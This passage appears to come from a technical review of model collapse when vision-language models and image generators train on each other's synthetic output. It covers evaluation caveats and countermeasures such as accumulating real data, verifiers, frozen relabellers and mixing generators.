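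FID scores above 200 would normally mean very poor pictures, but Hu and colleagues evaluated groups of only 200 pictures. The recognition network usually represents each picture as 2,048 numbers, and 200 pictures are far too few to estimate how those numbers vary together. Small samples raise FID, so even two sets of real photographs this small would score well above zero. These scores cannot be compared with the FIDs of 7 to 15 in Aubin and colleagues' experiments. The BLEU-4 scores are close to zero throughout, partly because BLIP-2's original captions were much longer than COCO's.

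The order of the results is more informative than their size, but some of the differences are uncertain. BLEU-4 was 0.017 ± 0.012 for the captioner alone and 0.032 ± 0.018 with a relabeller, so the ranges overlap. The paper gives no spread for joint training, but the FID for joint training is so much higher than the others that the effect is probably real, at least for these two models and this small dataset.

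### When synthetic pairs form a loop

Most systems that make image–text pairs use a fixed generator, and the VLM trains on its output once, so there is no recursive loop. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote chart code for LLaVA but was never trained on LLaVA's answers. Rare subjects can be missing from a single batch, but the loss doesn't compound.

Code-drawn images have extra protection against collapse because a plotting library doesn't learn, so it draws just as accurately in every generation. The LLM's choice of subjects and layouts can still narrow if it trains on its own output. MM-Zero trains in such a loop, and without a reward for variety, its choices narrowed to histograms. Training on text embeddings also leaves CLIP fixed, so the main risk there comes from the LLM that writes the captions.

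Synth² and SynthVLM also stop after one pass, but pairing a captioner with an image generator can easily become a loop. A VLM trained on generated pictures could caption the training set of the next image generator, whose pictures could then train the next VLM. Developers already take each of these steps separately, in SynthVLM for VLMs and in MONET for image generators. If successive releases trained on each other's output, the process would resemble Hu and colleagues' joint training, but with far more data and many more real photographs.

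Such a loop can also form by accident, because people publish generated pictures and captions on the web and developers collect their next training set there. Seddik and colleagues cite evidence that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion already contained synthetic images. Accumulation describes the web better than replacement does, since most old pages remain, but developers train on only a selection of it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that error seems to stabilise when models train on a random sample of accumulated data, although nobody had proved that it must.

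Developers don't select pairs at random, either. Keeping the pairs with the highest CLIPScore could speed up the loss of variety, because CLIPScore rose in Hu and colleagues' loop while the pictures lost their backgrounds. This is an inference from a small experiment, and the effect in a collection of billions of pairs is unknown.

### Preventing collapse

The best-supported precaution is to keep the original real data and add new real data. Accumulating data helped in every experiment Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran, and keeping a tenth of the original text limited the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' test. New real data can also bring back a lost concept. For example, a model that has forgotten accordions can learn about them again from real captions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible, but this applies only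 inside a closed loop with no new real data.

Xie and Hu discuss watermarks, hidden signals that let developers recognise and remove generated content. Watermarks work only if the generator adds them and they survive editing, and Turgeman and Tirer argue that reliably separating real from generated data isn't realistic. Their result shows that this separation isn't necessary, but detection is still useful because removing generated samples raises the share of real data. This speeds up convergence most when that share is small.

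Another approach is to have a verifier check the generated data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in linear regression, retraining on data accepted by a verifier pulls the model towards the verifier's own estimate. For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model's estimate starts at 9. If each round of retraining halves the model's distance to 11, its next estimates are 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 1 to 0 in the first round, then climbs back towards 1. A biased verifier can therefore help at first and do harm later, so developers need real data to decide when to stop retraining.

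Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with generated handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on just 500 real images. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images selected the 10% of generated digits that looked most realistic, and they trained the next generator on those. After 40 rounds, the best FID was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Quality collapsed without the verifier, and with weaker verifiers it plateaued early or declined.

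The verifier passed on information from the other real images, so the improvement didn't come from the 500 images alone. The verifier was also biased towards digits that were easy to draw, which the researchers think limited variety. A program that computes answers from a scene's geometry avoids this learned bias, but it can check only what it measures. Verified data can sometimes do better than real data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset beat the full human-written dataset.

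A frozen model can limit the drift in a similar way. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the relabeller had learned from human-made data and didn't change, so its errors couldn't grow from round to round. Relabelling with it lowered FID from 253.2 to 223.1, while letting both models train raised FID to 312.5. Adding "Synthetic image of" to the original captions lowered it to 244.5 and adding a meaningless "#" lowered it to 245.2, so the wording of the label evidently mattered little.

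Adding pictures from another frozen generator helped more. FID fell to 207.3 with a different version of Stable Diffusion and to 194.2 with Flux.1, a newer model. For captions, adding a second VLM raised BLEU-4 from 0.017 to 0.071, the best score in the experiment. Varying the settings of a single model had much smaller effects. Mixing models works partly because they make different mistakes, but Flux.1 and the second VLM may also have produced better data, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

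More careful generation may also help. Hu and colleagues found that using more than 50 denoising steps, the steps that turn noise into a picture, didn't improve the original Stable Diffusion's FID. But after ten generations, models that had used more steps produced better pictures, so small flaws that FID misses in one generation may matter once later models train on them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) instead selects training images by entropy, a measure of variety, and finds that this improves the quality of a generator's pictures and its ability to produce new ones.

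A fixed list of concepts, like those behind Synth² and SynthCLIP, directly addresses the accordion problem, because a subject stays in the requests even if the caption model would no longer produce it unprompted. Neither project tested this over repeated generations, and a list can't help if the image generator can no longer draw an accordion.

Counting how often a concept appears in the output can miss that kind of forgetting. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of its original level. Random changes to the pictures between rounds had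 pushed other items into the bag category while making the real bags less recognisable. Because the number of bags looked normal, a developer would have to look at the rare pictures to detect the problem.
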